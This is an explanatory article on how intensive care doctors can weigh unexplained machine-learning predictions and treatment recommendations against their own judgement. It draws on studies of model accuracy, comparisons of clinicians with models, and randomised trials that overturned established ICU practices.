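# How intensive care doctors should weigh an unexplained machine-learning recommendation that contradicts their judgement

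## What does it mean for a model and an intensive care doctor to disagree?

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital department for patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. It provides closer nursing than an ordinary ward, constant monitoring, and machines and drugs that support the lungs, heart or kidneys while doctors treat the underlying illness. The monitoring produces detailed patient records, which researchers have used to train machine-learning models, programs that find statistical patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Some of these models estimate what will happen to a patient, and others recommend a treatment. Sometimes a model's output contradicts the judgement of the doctor in charge and comes with no reasons that the doctor could check, and it is unclear how much weight the doctor should then give it.

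### The data and the models

*Quantifying the volume of documented clinical information in critical illness* (Manor-Shulman, Beyene and colleagues, 2008) reports that one children's ICU documented a median of 1,348 items per patient per day between 2000 and 2005, and that the average rose by 26% over that period. Newer archives are much larger. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) used an archive from a unit in Bern, Switzerland, with over three billion data points from some 54,000 admissions. It held nearly 5,000 kinds of measurement, test result and treatment setting, with monitor readings every two minutes.

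Doctors use a small part of the available patient data. *Data utilization for medical decision making* reports that doctors, asked which information they had used when admitting a patient to intensive care, named a median of 11 kinds. Kildal (2026), in *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, describes the same pattern at the bedside in Stockholm, where much of the data is scattered across separate systems and plays little part in decisions. Eleven kinds of information may be enough if they are well chosen. Doctors also know things that no database holds, such as how the patient looks compared with an hour ago. So when a model and a doctor disagree, they have often started from different evidence.

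The available models fall into a few types. One type, the early-warning model, runs in the background and raises an alarm. Hyland and colleagues built one, circEWS, for circulatory failure, which they defined as raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) together with either low blood pressure or a need for drugs to support the circulation. Every five minutes, the model uses the patient's measurements to score the risk of circulatory failure within eight hours. If the score passes a set threshold, the system sounds an alarm, then holds back further ones for 30 minutes to spare staff repeated alarms. On past records, it caught 90% of episodes, with 82% identified more than two hours ahead.

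A risk prediction model gives the probability of a named event, such as death or kidney failure. Most research has been on models of this kind. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,263 studies from July 2020 to June 2024. Of the models' aims, 29% were predicting death, 29% were predicting complications and 4% were recommending a treatment. A model that recommends treatment might name a drug dose for the next hour. The best-known model of this type is the AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis.

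Few of these models have reached patients. Berkhout and colleagues found that only 25 of the studies (2%) had placed a model in a clinical environment, and in five of those the staff never saw its output. None of the studies had put a model trained by reinforcement learning into the clinical workflow. This method, which learns which actions lead to good results later, is the usual basis for dose recommendations. The count covers published research, but hospitals can also buy models. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) note in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* that vendors increasingly sell ready-made systems for detecting sepsis and deterioration, which vary in performance and in how much the vendor discloses.

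### Predictions and treatment recommendations

A prediction, such as "this patient will probably develop kidney failure", needs different evidence from a treatment recommendation, such as "give less fluid", even though the two may look alike on the same screen.

Researchers can test a model's predictions by comparing them with what happened to many patients. A treatment recommendation makes a claim about two possible futures, for example that a patient would do better with less fluid than with more. Only one of them happens, so no single outcome can confirm the advice. Researchers need to compare groups of similar patients who received different treatments, ideally because a trial assigned the treatments at random. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that studies of diagnosis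 can usually score advice against an accepted right answer, but no such answer exists for managing blood pressure and fluids in sepsis.

A model can predict which patients will die without showing which treatment would help them. Suppose it has learned that patients on high doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, often die. The pattern may be real and useful for forecasting, but it does not show that lowering the dose would save anyone, because doctors give high doses to the sickest patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis, warns that vasopressor dose, lactate and mechanical ventilation may each reflect how ill the patient is or how the patient has responded to treatment.

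### An invented patient

This patient and all the figures about her are invented. She is 64, and her pneumonia has led to sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. She is now in septic shock. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* gives the usual definition, which is that despite adequate fluid, a patient needs a vasopressor to maintain blood pressure and has a lactate level that stays above 2 millimoles per litre. In many of the groups studied, more than 40% of patients with septic shock died.

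Two models are running at her bedside, and neither gives reasons for its output. One predicts a 40% risk of serious kidney injury within the next two days. The doctor, who has just examined her, would say 10%. The other model recommends no more fluid and a higher dose of vasopressor. The doctor plans a fluid bolus, a rapid infusion meant to fill the circulation and raise blood flow to her organs.

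Neither the doctor's plan nor the second model's advice is unusual. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes the main international guidelines, updated them in 2026. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* reports that they put fluids before vasopressors, while ICU Management & Practice (2026) describes them as a move towards earlier vasopressors, with fluid guided by repeated assessment of the individual patient. Both can be fair summaries, and neither sets the dose for this woman in the next hour. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) states that the best doses of fluid and vasopressor for an individual with sepsis remain unknown. In the study's simulation, doctors with identical information prescribed widely different amounts. The second model contradicts this doctor but might have agreed with the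 colleague on the next shift.

The model's 40% and the doctor's 10% for her risk of kidney injury conflict only if they refer to the same event, over the same period, under the same treatment. Both may be reasonable if the model counts milder injuries that the doctor would not call serious. Both may also be reasonable if the doctor assumes that the bolus will work, while the model's estimate reflects the mix of treatments that past patients received.

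Both figures can be sound even when the question is exactly the same. Imagine 100 patients who look to the doctor just as this woman does, of whom 10 will develop serious kidney injury. The doctor's 10% is correct for that group. Now suppose the model uses measurements the doctor has not taken in to divide the 100 into 15 patients at 40% risk, of whom six will develop the injury, and 85 at about 5%, of whom four will. Both estimates are still correct, but the model's is more informative for a patient among the 15. Equally, a doctor who has noticed something absent from the database could be right to say 10% when the model correctly gives 40% for everyone who shares the patient's recorded data.

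### What "unexplained" and "accurate" mean

An unexplained model, or black box, is one whose output reaches the doctor without reasons that the doctor can check. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* quotes a definition in which the model's inner workings are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for a person to interpret. A vendor's secret formula is an example of the first kind. The full version of circEWS is an example of the second, because it combines many decision trees that draw on 500 quantities. Someone could print out every tree and still be unable to say why a particular alarm went off. The researchers used a separate method to rank the inputs by influence, but the ranking doesn't show how the model combined them. Doctors can be opaque too. Festor and colleagues remark that the reasons people give after a decision are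 sometimes a poor guide to how they reached it.

When a doctor cannot check a model's reasons, they have to rely on its track record, which researchers describe in two main ways. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It can be measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed kidney injury than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match how often the event happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event.

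A model can rank patients by risk well without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. One that gave 6% to every patient who later had kidney injury and 5% to everybody else would have an AUROC of 1, but its percentages would be badly wrong. One that gave every patient the unit's average rate would be well calibrated overall but couldn't tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The 40% predicted for the invented patient is useful as a probability only if the model is calibrated for patients like her, and researchers tend not to report calibration. Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, gathered 34 systematic reviews and found AUROCs from about 0.54 to 0.99 for models that forecast outcomes, but the reviews rarely addressed calibration.

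A high AUROC can also make a model look better than it is. Hyland and colleagues reported 0.94 for their full model, but a simple decision tree they tested, which used only the latest blood pressure, lactate and drug dose, reached 0.88. Much of the ranking was therefore easy, and the disagreements that trouble a doctor are unlikely to come from that part.

### Why overall accuracy does not settle one disagreement

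Pinsky and colleagues point out that good discrimination does not show that a model is good enough for decisions about individual patients. A sepsis model described by Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* illustrates this. Its specificity was 98% and its sensitivity was 26%, so it raised no alarm for 98% of patients without sepsis and raised one for 26% of those with it. If 100 in every 1,000 patients have sepsis (a rate assumed for illustration), the model raises 26 correct alarms and 18 false ones. It is right about 908 of the 1,000 patients, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right about 900.

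An alarm from this model also deserves much more weight than silence. After an alarm, the chance of sepsis is 26 in 44, or about 59%, up from 10%. After silence, it is 74 in 956, or about 8%. A doctor who suspects sepsis therefore learns a good deal from an alarm but almost nothing from silence. The 91% accuracy figure combines both cases, so it doesn't help the doctor judge either one.

Another weakness of overall accuracy is that it mostly reflects the cases on which doctor and model agree. Suppose both give a yes-or-no answer for 1,000 patients, the model is right for 920, and they disagree about 100. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right. If the doctor is right for 900 patients overall, the model must have been right in 60 of the 100 disagreements. If the doctor is right for 940, the same model was right in only 40. A model with 92% accuracy can therefore be right in most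 of its disagreements with a doctor or wrong in most of them, depending on how accurate the doctor is. Even the better figure is an average over 100 patients and may not hold for the one the doctor is treating.

### The oracle dilemma

When a model's advice matches the doctor's plan, it may reassure the doctor or prompt the same action sooner while the doctor is busy at another bed, but it doesn't change the treatment. A model can improve on the doctor's choices only when it disagrees with them, which is also when a faulty model can harm patients. Whether the model is right or wrong, the doctor at the bedside sees only a number or a dose that seems wrong, with no reasons given.

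Festor and colleagues at Imperial College London call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The oracle's recommendations lead to better outcomes on average but are sometimes worse for a particular patient, and the user has no context for telling when. For most intensive care models, though, nobody has shown that following them improves outcomes on average. Kildal makes this point, citing a count of only 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings, across all of medicine and worldwide, up to 2024. The doctor in the invented case therefore has to consider whether the second model is any good, as well as whether it is right about this patient.

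A doctor can trust a model's recommendation too much or too little. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output because a machine produced it, even against other evidence. Suppose the doctor has just seen on an ultrasound scan that the woman's heart is poorly filled, which favours the bolus. Dropping the plan merely because the screen shows different advice would be automation bias. Changing it because the model had done well in trials on similar patients would not be, since a good record is evidence. *Human Centred AI in Critical Care* warns that over-reliance is a particular danger in intensive care, where staff already have a great deal to keep in mind. Pinsky and colleagues describe the opposite problem, that a black-box output's complexity may keep doctors from valuing it when it clashes with clinical intuition. A doctor who discounted every such output would avoid the model's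 errors but also lose any benefit it could have offered.

Festor and colleagues conclude that doctors must use critical thinking to separate new and better advice from harmful advice. That is hard to dispute, but a doctor who is given no reasons for "no more fluid" has to assess it largely with the same clinical judgement that produced the plan for a bolus. If that judgement is mistaken about this woman, the doctor may well reject a correct recommendation.

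## How often is the doctor's own judgement wrong?

Researchers who compared doctors' predictions with outcomes have mostly found that doctors rank patients by risk fairly well, although in the study closest to the invented patient's case, doctors overestimated the risks. Doctors' reasoning about treatment has a worse record. Several practices that seemed plainly sensible had no effect or increased deaths when researchers tested them in randomised trials.

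### Predicting kidney injury

*Machine learning versus physicians' prediction of acute kidney injury* (Flechet, Falini and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors with the AKIpredictor, a set of machine-learning models that estimate the risk of acute kidney injury (AKI) from routine data such as blood glucose, lactate and urine output. For two months in 2018, the researchers asked doctors in five ICUs at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium to estimate, as a percentage, each new patient's risk of developing moderate or severe AKI within a week. The doctors did this at admission, on the first morning and after 24 hours, without seeing the models' estimates. The study included 43 doctors, just over half of them junior, and 252 patients, of whom 30 (12%) developed moderate or severe AKI.

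| | At admission | First morning | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with both estimates | 120 | 187 | 89 |
| Doctors' AUROC | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| P-value for the difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Thresholds at which the doctors' estimates were useful | 0–26% | 0–10%, 90–96% | 0–36%, 40–48%, 50–67%, 80–100% |
| Thresholds at which the model's estimates were useful | 0–74% | 0–48% | 0–58% (0–50% in the paper's abstract) |

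The doctors ranked patients slightly better than the model each time, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This does not show that the two were equally good, because the study included so few injuries that it could easily have missed a real difference. At admission, the 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.69 to 0.92 for the doctors and from 0.62 to 0.88 for the model.

The doctors did worse on calibration because they overestimated the risk. How much this matters depends on the *treatment threshold*, the probability above which treating does more expected good than not treating. The threshold is low for a safe, cheap measure and high for a dangerous drug. *Net benefit* is the number of patients a doctor following the estimates would treat correctly, minus the number they would treat needlessly multiplied by the threshold divided by one minus the threshold. A needless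 treatment therefore cancels one-ninth of a correct one at a threshold of 10%, and a whole one at 50%.

Suppose a doctor estimates that 20 of 100 patients each have a more than 50% chance of developing kidney injury, and eight of the 20 develop it. At a 50% threshold, the net benefit is 8 minus 12, or −4 per 100 patients, so treating nobody would have been better. The doctor may have ranked all 100 patients very well but still done harm by overestimating their risk.

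The last two rows of the table give the thresholds at which the estimates did better than both treating everyone and treating no one. At admission and on the first morning, the model's estimates were useful over a much wider range than the doctors'. The comparison after 24 hours is less clear, because only 89 patients had both estimates. The model had the higher net benefit at most thresholds up to 50%, but the doctors' estimates were still useful at some higher ones.

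The doctors' overestimates would have done little harm with the treatment that kidney patients get now. Flechet and colleagues note that prevention consists mainly of keeping the circulation stable and avoiding drugs that damage the kidneys, which is reasonable care for almost anyone. The model's better calibration would matter more for deciding who gets a toxic or expensive new drug, or for choosing high-risk patients for a trial.

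The researchers also asked the doctors to predict, yes or no, whether each patient would develop the injury. Of the patients who went on to develop it, the doctors correctly identified 55% at admission and 85% on the first morning. Most "yes" predictions were wrong at every stage, with only 33% correct at admission, 31% on the first morning and 43% after 24 hours. "No" predictions were correct at least 94% of the time, which is easier to achieve when most patients never develop the injury.

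Senior doctors ranked patients better than junior ones at all three points, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.81 at admission and 0.96 against 0.90 after 24 hours. At those two points, highly confident predictions also ranked patients better than the rest, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.74 at admission. On the first morning there was almost no difference between them. The researchers suggest that a doctor in doubt might find the model worth consulting.

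Several features of the study favoured the doctors. They could answer up to three hours after the model's cut-off, and on the first morning they answered an average of 140 minutes after it, so they may have seen newer results. When several doctors had assessed the same patient, the researchers averaged their estimates, which tends to cancel individual errors, but a patient at night may have only one doctor. The developers had built the model to predict injury defined by a blood test, but the study also counted falls in urine output.

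The Leuven results are little help in judging whether the doctor in the invented case is too low at 10% or the model too high at 40%. When doctors in Leuven were wrong, they usually overestimated, which is no reason to raise the doctor's figure. But neither their record nor the model's transfers well to a woman in septic shock. In Leuven, 61% of patients had come in for planned care, many of them after heart surgery, and only 8% had suspected sepsis. The model had also done slightly worse on septic patients when its developers first tested it.

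Flechet and colleagues then combined the two sets of estimates using logistic regression, a standard method for fitting probabilities to yes-or-no outcomes. The combined estimates ranked patients no better than the doctors' own, but they were better calibrated and had a higher net benefit over a wider range of thresholds. This improvement is weaker evidence for the model than it may appear, because fitting a regression rescales the doctors' estimates, which would have corrected their overestimation even if the model's estimates had been worthless. A fairer test of what the model added would compare the combined estimates with the doctors' own after the same rescaling.

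### Other comparisons of doctors and models

Lee (2020), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?*, observed that researchers often compare models with doctors at reading scans but seldom at predicting outcomes. One reason is that doctors don't routinely write down predictions that a researcher could score. Lee also argued that models tend to predict most accurately in cases where the outcome is already obvious to a doctor.

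Researchers more often compare a new model with a severity score, which adds up points for abnormal findings, than with doctors' judgement. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of sepsis models, 69 of which used data from MIMIC, a public archive of patient records from a Boston hospital. It summarises 17 direct comparisons from nine studies, all between models and conventional scores. The models usually performed better, by widely varying margins.

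Predicting better than a scoring system may not be hard. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) pooled studies of mortality predictions from the first 24 hours of intensive care and found an AUROC of 0.85 for doctors and 0.63 for scoring systems.

Doctors are better at predicting death than at predicting how survivors will fare. Detsky, Harhay and colleagues followed about 300 patients from five ICUs in Philadelphia for six months (*Discriminative Accuracy of Physician and Nurse Predictions*, 2017). Doctors had predicted death about six times as often for patients who died as for those who lived. They had predicted lasting problems with thinking and memory only about 2.4 times as often for patients who had them as for those who did not, and for nurses this ratio was 1.5. Adding the doctors' and nurses' predictions to a statistical model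 of clinical data still improved its predictions of death, so they contained information that the clinical data lacked.

However, a prediction of death in intensive care can help cause the death. A doctor who expects a patient to die may advise the family to stop life support, and the death then counts as a correct prediction. This could make doctors look more accurate than they are, and nobody can tell from the outcome alone which of these patients might have lived. Predictions of kidney injury are less prone to this problem, though a warning could prompt care that prevents the injury and makes a correct warning look false.

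Machine-learning models have so far tended to outperform doctors in direct comparisons, but most of these took place outside intensive care. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model against four internists on 100 emergency patients with sepsis in Maastricht, the Netherlands, 13 of whom died within 31 days. The model had been trained on other such patients from Maastricht. It had an AUROC of 0.85, while the doctors averaged 0.74. It identified 92% of the deaths, against 72% for the doctors, with a similar rate of false alarms.

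The model predicted 12 of the 13 deaths (92%), and the doctors predicted an average of nine or ten (72%). The paper's 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity, 87% to 95%, is far too narrow for a sample of 13 deaths. A standard exact calculation gives about 64% to nearly 100%. The doctors worked from simulated records, so they lacked whatever they might have learned at the bedside. Agreement between pairs of doctors, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.46 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so at least some of them were often wrong.

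In a later trial at the same hospital, doctors assessed patients in person. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that 90 of the 1,303 emergency patients died within 31 days. A model called RISKINDEX, which uses age, sex and routine laboratory tests, had an AUROC of 0.84, while doctors' intuition scored between 0.73 and 0.76, depending on the question. The model's score differed from what doctors expected for about half of the patients who had one, but doctors changed their plan because of it for only one of 644.

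The questions probably put the doctors at a disadvantage. The model was built to predict death within 31 days, but only one of the doctors' questions was about that. According to *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*, it asked whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. A yes-or-no answer can sort patients into only two groups, which limits its AUROC. The other questions asked for ratings of concern and severity from 1 to 10, but a patient can be very ill and worry the doctor a great deal and still be likely to recover. The model also performed worse than it had in earlier tests at three other hospitals, for which the study protocol gives AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98.

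In the newest comparison from intensive care, *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues asked ICU clinicians to predict imminent circulatory and respiratory failure and compared their predictions with those of published models. The early results favour the models and suggest that clinicians and models could complement each other, but the abstract gives no figures. One co-author, Faltys, helped develop the circulatory-failure alarm circEWS, so an independent team would need to repeat the comparison.

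Large language models have also done well at diagnosis. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model, given medical profiles and histories, reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. This result has limited relevance to the ICU, because diagnosing a patient from a written case is a different task from predicting what will happen to a patient already under treatment.

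### Statistical rules and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. In nearly all of them, the rule did at least as well as the clinician. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported the same pattern across almost 100 comparisons, mostly from psychology and psychiatry.

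*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were roughly level. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview with the person, so seeing the patient does not necessarily improve a prediction.

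Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained the advantage partly by consistency. A rule always gives the same answer to the same data, whereas a clinician's answer may shift with fatigue, a recent memorable case or the order the facts arrive in. A rule also weights each fact by how strongly it was associated with the outcome in past cases. Clinicians have to learn those weights from experience, and they often never hear how their patients fared. Inconsistency is a familiar problem in intensive care. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (Wu, Shirley and colleagues, 2025) reports that discharge practice varies and that doctors often recognise late that a patient is ready to leave.

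Despite these results, a doctor can still be right to overrule a statistical prediction. Meehl himself described the best-known exception. Suppose a rule predicts that a man will go to the cinema on a given evening because he nearly always does. An observer who knows that he broke his leg that morning and is in a cast should ignore the rule. Broken legs are too rare in the past cases behind the rule for it to account for them, but their effect is obvious.

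An intensive care doctor may know something similar. The model might have predicted kidney injury because the invented patient's urine output was low, but the nurse has just found that the patient's catheter is blocked. The doctor would then have good reason to discount the 40%. A general feeling that the patient "doesn't look like a kidney case" is a much weaker reason, because statistical rules have so often matched or beaten that kind of overall impression.

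Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule tend to find too many exceptions. If a yes-or-no rule is right for 80% of patients, overruling it helps only in a group for whom it is wrong more than half the time, which is more than two and a half times its usual error rate. To identify such a group, the doctor usually needs something stronger than a mild doubt, such as a decisive fact.

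The old findings apply only partly to an unexplained ICU model. Most of the rules were short enough that anyone could see they did not account for broken legs. A doctor facing a model with hundreds of inputs may not know whether it has already used the fact that seems decisive. If the doctor notices a rising lactate and adjusts the model's figure upwards, the lactate may count twice. The rules in these studies had also been tested on people like those they were meant for. Many hospital models have not, so a given model may be poor despite the good record of other statistical methods.

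Lee makes a stronger case for the doctor, arguing that what clinicians perceive with their senses is mostly missing from electronic records and may be critical. The Philadelphia results support this for predictions of death, but Grove's finding about interviews is a reason not to assume it holds in every case. Bedside information helps when it is relevant and the doctor gives it the right weight, and a doctor can easily misjudge how much an accurate observation matters.

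### Treatments that trials overturned

Doctors have to choose treatments before anyone knows for certain what works, and they usually reason from how the body functions. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflammation fills much of the lungs with fluid. Doctors traditionally set the ventilator to deliver large breaths to these patients, which kept oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood near normal. But only part of the lung could still take in air, and a large breath might overstretch that part.

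The ARDS Network (2000), in *Ventilation with Lower Tidal Volumes*, randomly assigned 861 patients to breaths of 12 or 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight. In the large-breath group, 39.8% died, compared with 31.0% in the small-breath group. During the first days, patients on large breaths had better oxygen levels, so a doctor watching the monitor would have concluded that the more dangerous setting was working better.

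Critically ill patients often have high blood glucose, and those with the highest levels die more often, so it made sense to lower it to normal with insulin. *Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients* (Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues, 2001) reported a trial of this at a surgical ICU in Leuven. Among 1,548 patients, 4.6% of those under tight glucose control died in intensive care, compared with 8.0% of those given the usual care of the time. Many ICUs adopted the practice.

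Eight years later, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR investigators, 2009) reported a trial of 6,104 patients in several countries. By 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of those whose doctors allowed glucose of up to 10 millimoles per litre. Dangerously low glucose occurred in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others. Leuven's patients had received much of their early nutrition as glucose through a vein, which may partly explain the different results. *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues, 2023) reported a trial of tight control without that feeding and with a computer algorithm to guide the insulin. The trial found no meaningful difference in deaths among 9,230 patients.

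So a single randomised trial can also mislead, particularly if it comes from one hospital with unusual routines. A larger trial in many hospitals later corrected the result.

Doctors had also long given blood to critically ill patients whose haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, fell below about 10 grams per decilitre. *A Multicenter, Randomized, Controlled Clinical Trial of Transfusion Requirements in Critical Care* (Hébert, Wells and colleagues, 1999) reports the TRICC trial, which tested this practice in 838 patients. One group received blood when haemoglobin fell below 10, the other only when it fell below 7. After 30 days, 23.3% of the first group and 18.7% of the second had died. The difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.11), so the trial did not prove that extra blood was harmful overall, but it removed the case for giving it routinely. Among the less severely ill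 patients, the difference was larger, at 16.1% against 8.7%.

The lower threshold does not suit everyone. *Restrictive vs Liberal Transfusion Strategy in Patients With Acute Brain Injury* (Taccone, Rynkowski Bittencourt and colleagues, 2024) found poor neurological outcomes in 72.6% of patients with a threshold of 7 and 62.6% with a threshold of 9. For these patients, doctors' older instinct to give more blood was closer to right than the rule that replaced it.

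Doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because these people are more likely to die suddenly and the drugs suppress the extra beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which showed that this judgement was wrong. The trial enrolled only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, so the drugs were doing what doctors prescribed them for. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

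A more recent example is the use of vitamin C for sepsis. *Hydrocortisone, Vitamin C, and Thiamine for the Treatment of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Marik, Khangoora and colleagues, 2017) compared 47 patients who received this combination with 47 treated earlier at the same hospital without it. Of those given the combination, 8.5% died, against 40.4% of the earlier patients, and some doctors began giving vitamin C. *Intravenous Vitamin C in Adults with Sepsis in the Intensive Care Unit* (Lamontagne, Masse and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 872 septic patients on vasopressors to vitamin C alone or placebo. By 28 days, 44.5% of the vitamin C group had died or still needed organ support, against 38.5% of the placebo group. The trial did not test the full combination, but its results showed no sign of the large benefit the first study had suggested.

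These selected examples don't give an error rate for medical judgement. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) came closer in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*. They went through just over 3,000 trials and found 396, or about 13%, that contradicted an established practice. About a tenth of the reversals were in critical care. This doesn't mean that 13% of all practice is wrong, because researchers tend to test treatments that somebody already doubts, and leading journals are more likely to publish surprising results.

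### Why the reasoning failed

In most of these cases doctors relied on a *surrogate measure*, something easy to observe that they treated as a stand-in for survival. Blood oxygen, glucose, haemoglobin and extra heartbeats all change within minutes or days and are associated with death. But a surrogate may only reflect how ill the patient is, as a high vasopressor dose does, or correcting it may cause harm elsewhere that outweighs the benefit.

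The doctors' reasoning about the body was also reasonable but incomplete. Blood does carry oxygen, very low haemoglobin does kill, and extra heartbeats can trigger a fatal rhythm. But the doctors overlooked the treatments' other effects, such as overstretched lungs or low glucose. They also couldn't tell which effects would be larger, because knowing how a treatment works seldom shows how large each effect will be.

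Experience did not correct these errors because an individual doctor sees too few patients and never sees the same patient treated both ways. At the death rates in the ARDS Network trial, a doctor who treats 20 patients with ARDS each year would see about eight die if they were ventilated with large breaths and about six with small ones. Luck alone would change the number of deaths by more than that from year to year. In the NICE-SUGAR trial, tight glucose control led to about one extra death for every 38 patients, too small a difference for anyone to notice on a ward.

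Memory also makes it harder for doctors to judge whether a treatment works. It is easy to credit a bold treatment when a patient recovers, but a patient who dies may seem to have been too ill to save. Most of the patients given large breaths survived, so any doctor who used this treatment could recall many good results.

Common sense is still useful at the bedside. Doctors act on it hundreds of times a day in ways nobody would think of testing, such as reconnecting a loose ventilator tube. It is most reliable when the effect is large, quick and visible, and least reliable when the effect on survival is small and appears weeks later, as with a somewhat higher dose or a somewhat lower target. Treatment models usually give advice about choices of this second kind.

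Doctors discovered the mistakes behind these reversals by comparing randomly assigned groups of patients. A model that hasn't been tested this way has no better claim to be right than the doctors had before the trials, and it may have learned from records of the same mistaken practices. The reversals are therefore not a reason to follow such a model over a doctor.

Researchers can gather this kind of evidence for a model even if nobody can explain its output. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which a model analysed electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The reduction was mainly among patients the model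 had classed as high risk. The trial supports giving doctors these warnings in similar hospitals, but it does not show that every warning was right. The model did not recommend treatments, so the benefit depended on what the doctors chose to do.

Researchers have tested something close to the second disagreement over the invented patient, though without a model. *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock* (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 1,554 patients who had already received at least a litre of fluid to restricted or standard fluid. By 90 days, 42.3% of the restricted group and 42.1% of the standard group had died. On average, then, neither giving more fluid, as the doctor is inclined to do, nor stopping, as the model advises, has an advantage. The trial does not show whether some patients did better with more fluid and others with less,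 so it does not settle which treatment would be better for this woman.

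## How can an accurate model be wrong about one patient?

The usual measures of accuracy miss some of a machine-learning model's mistakes. A model is wrong about a patient when its risk estimate is far from the risk she faces under the care her doctor plans to give. A prediction is not wrong merely because the less likely outcome happened. A doctor can sometimes spot an error at the bedside without any explanation from the model. A hospital can find other errors only by comparing the model's predictions with what happened to its own patients, which researchers call local validation.

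### Good care that looks like low risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations nobody could interpret. On one of the project's datasets, the networks had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

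Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) noted in a later talk.

This problem is a form of *confounding by treatment*. Doctors give one group of patients extra care, which improves their outcomes, and the model links the improvement to the patients' condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when doctors treat them intensively, and 20% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would predict a 6% risk of death. If doctors relied on that prediction to send these patients home, 20% would die.

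Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because those patients received the same extra care and the predictions of low risk came true. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that such a model would work well for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment.

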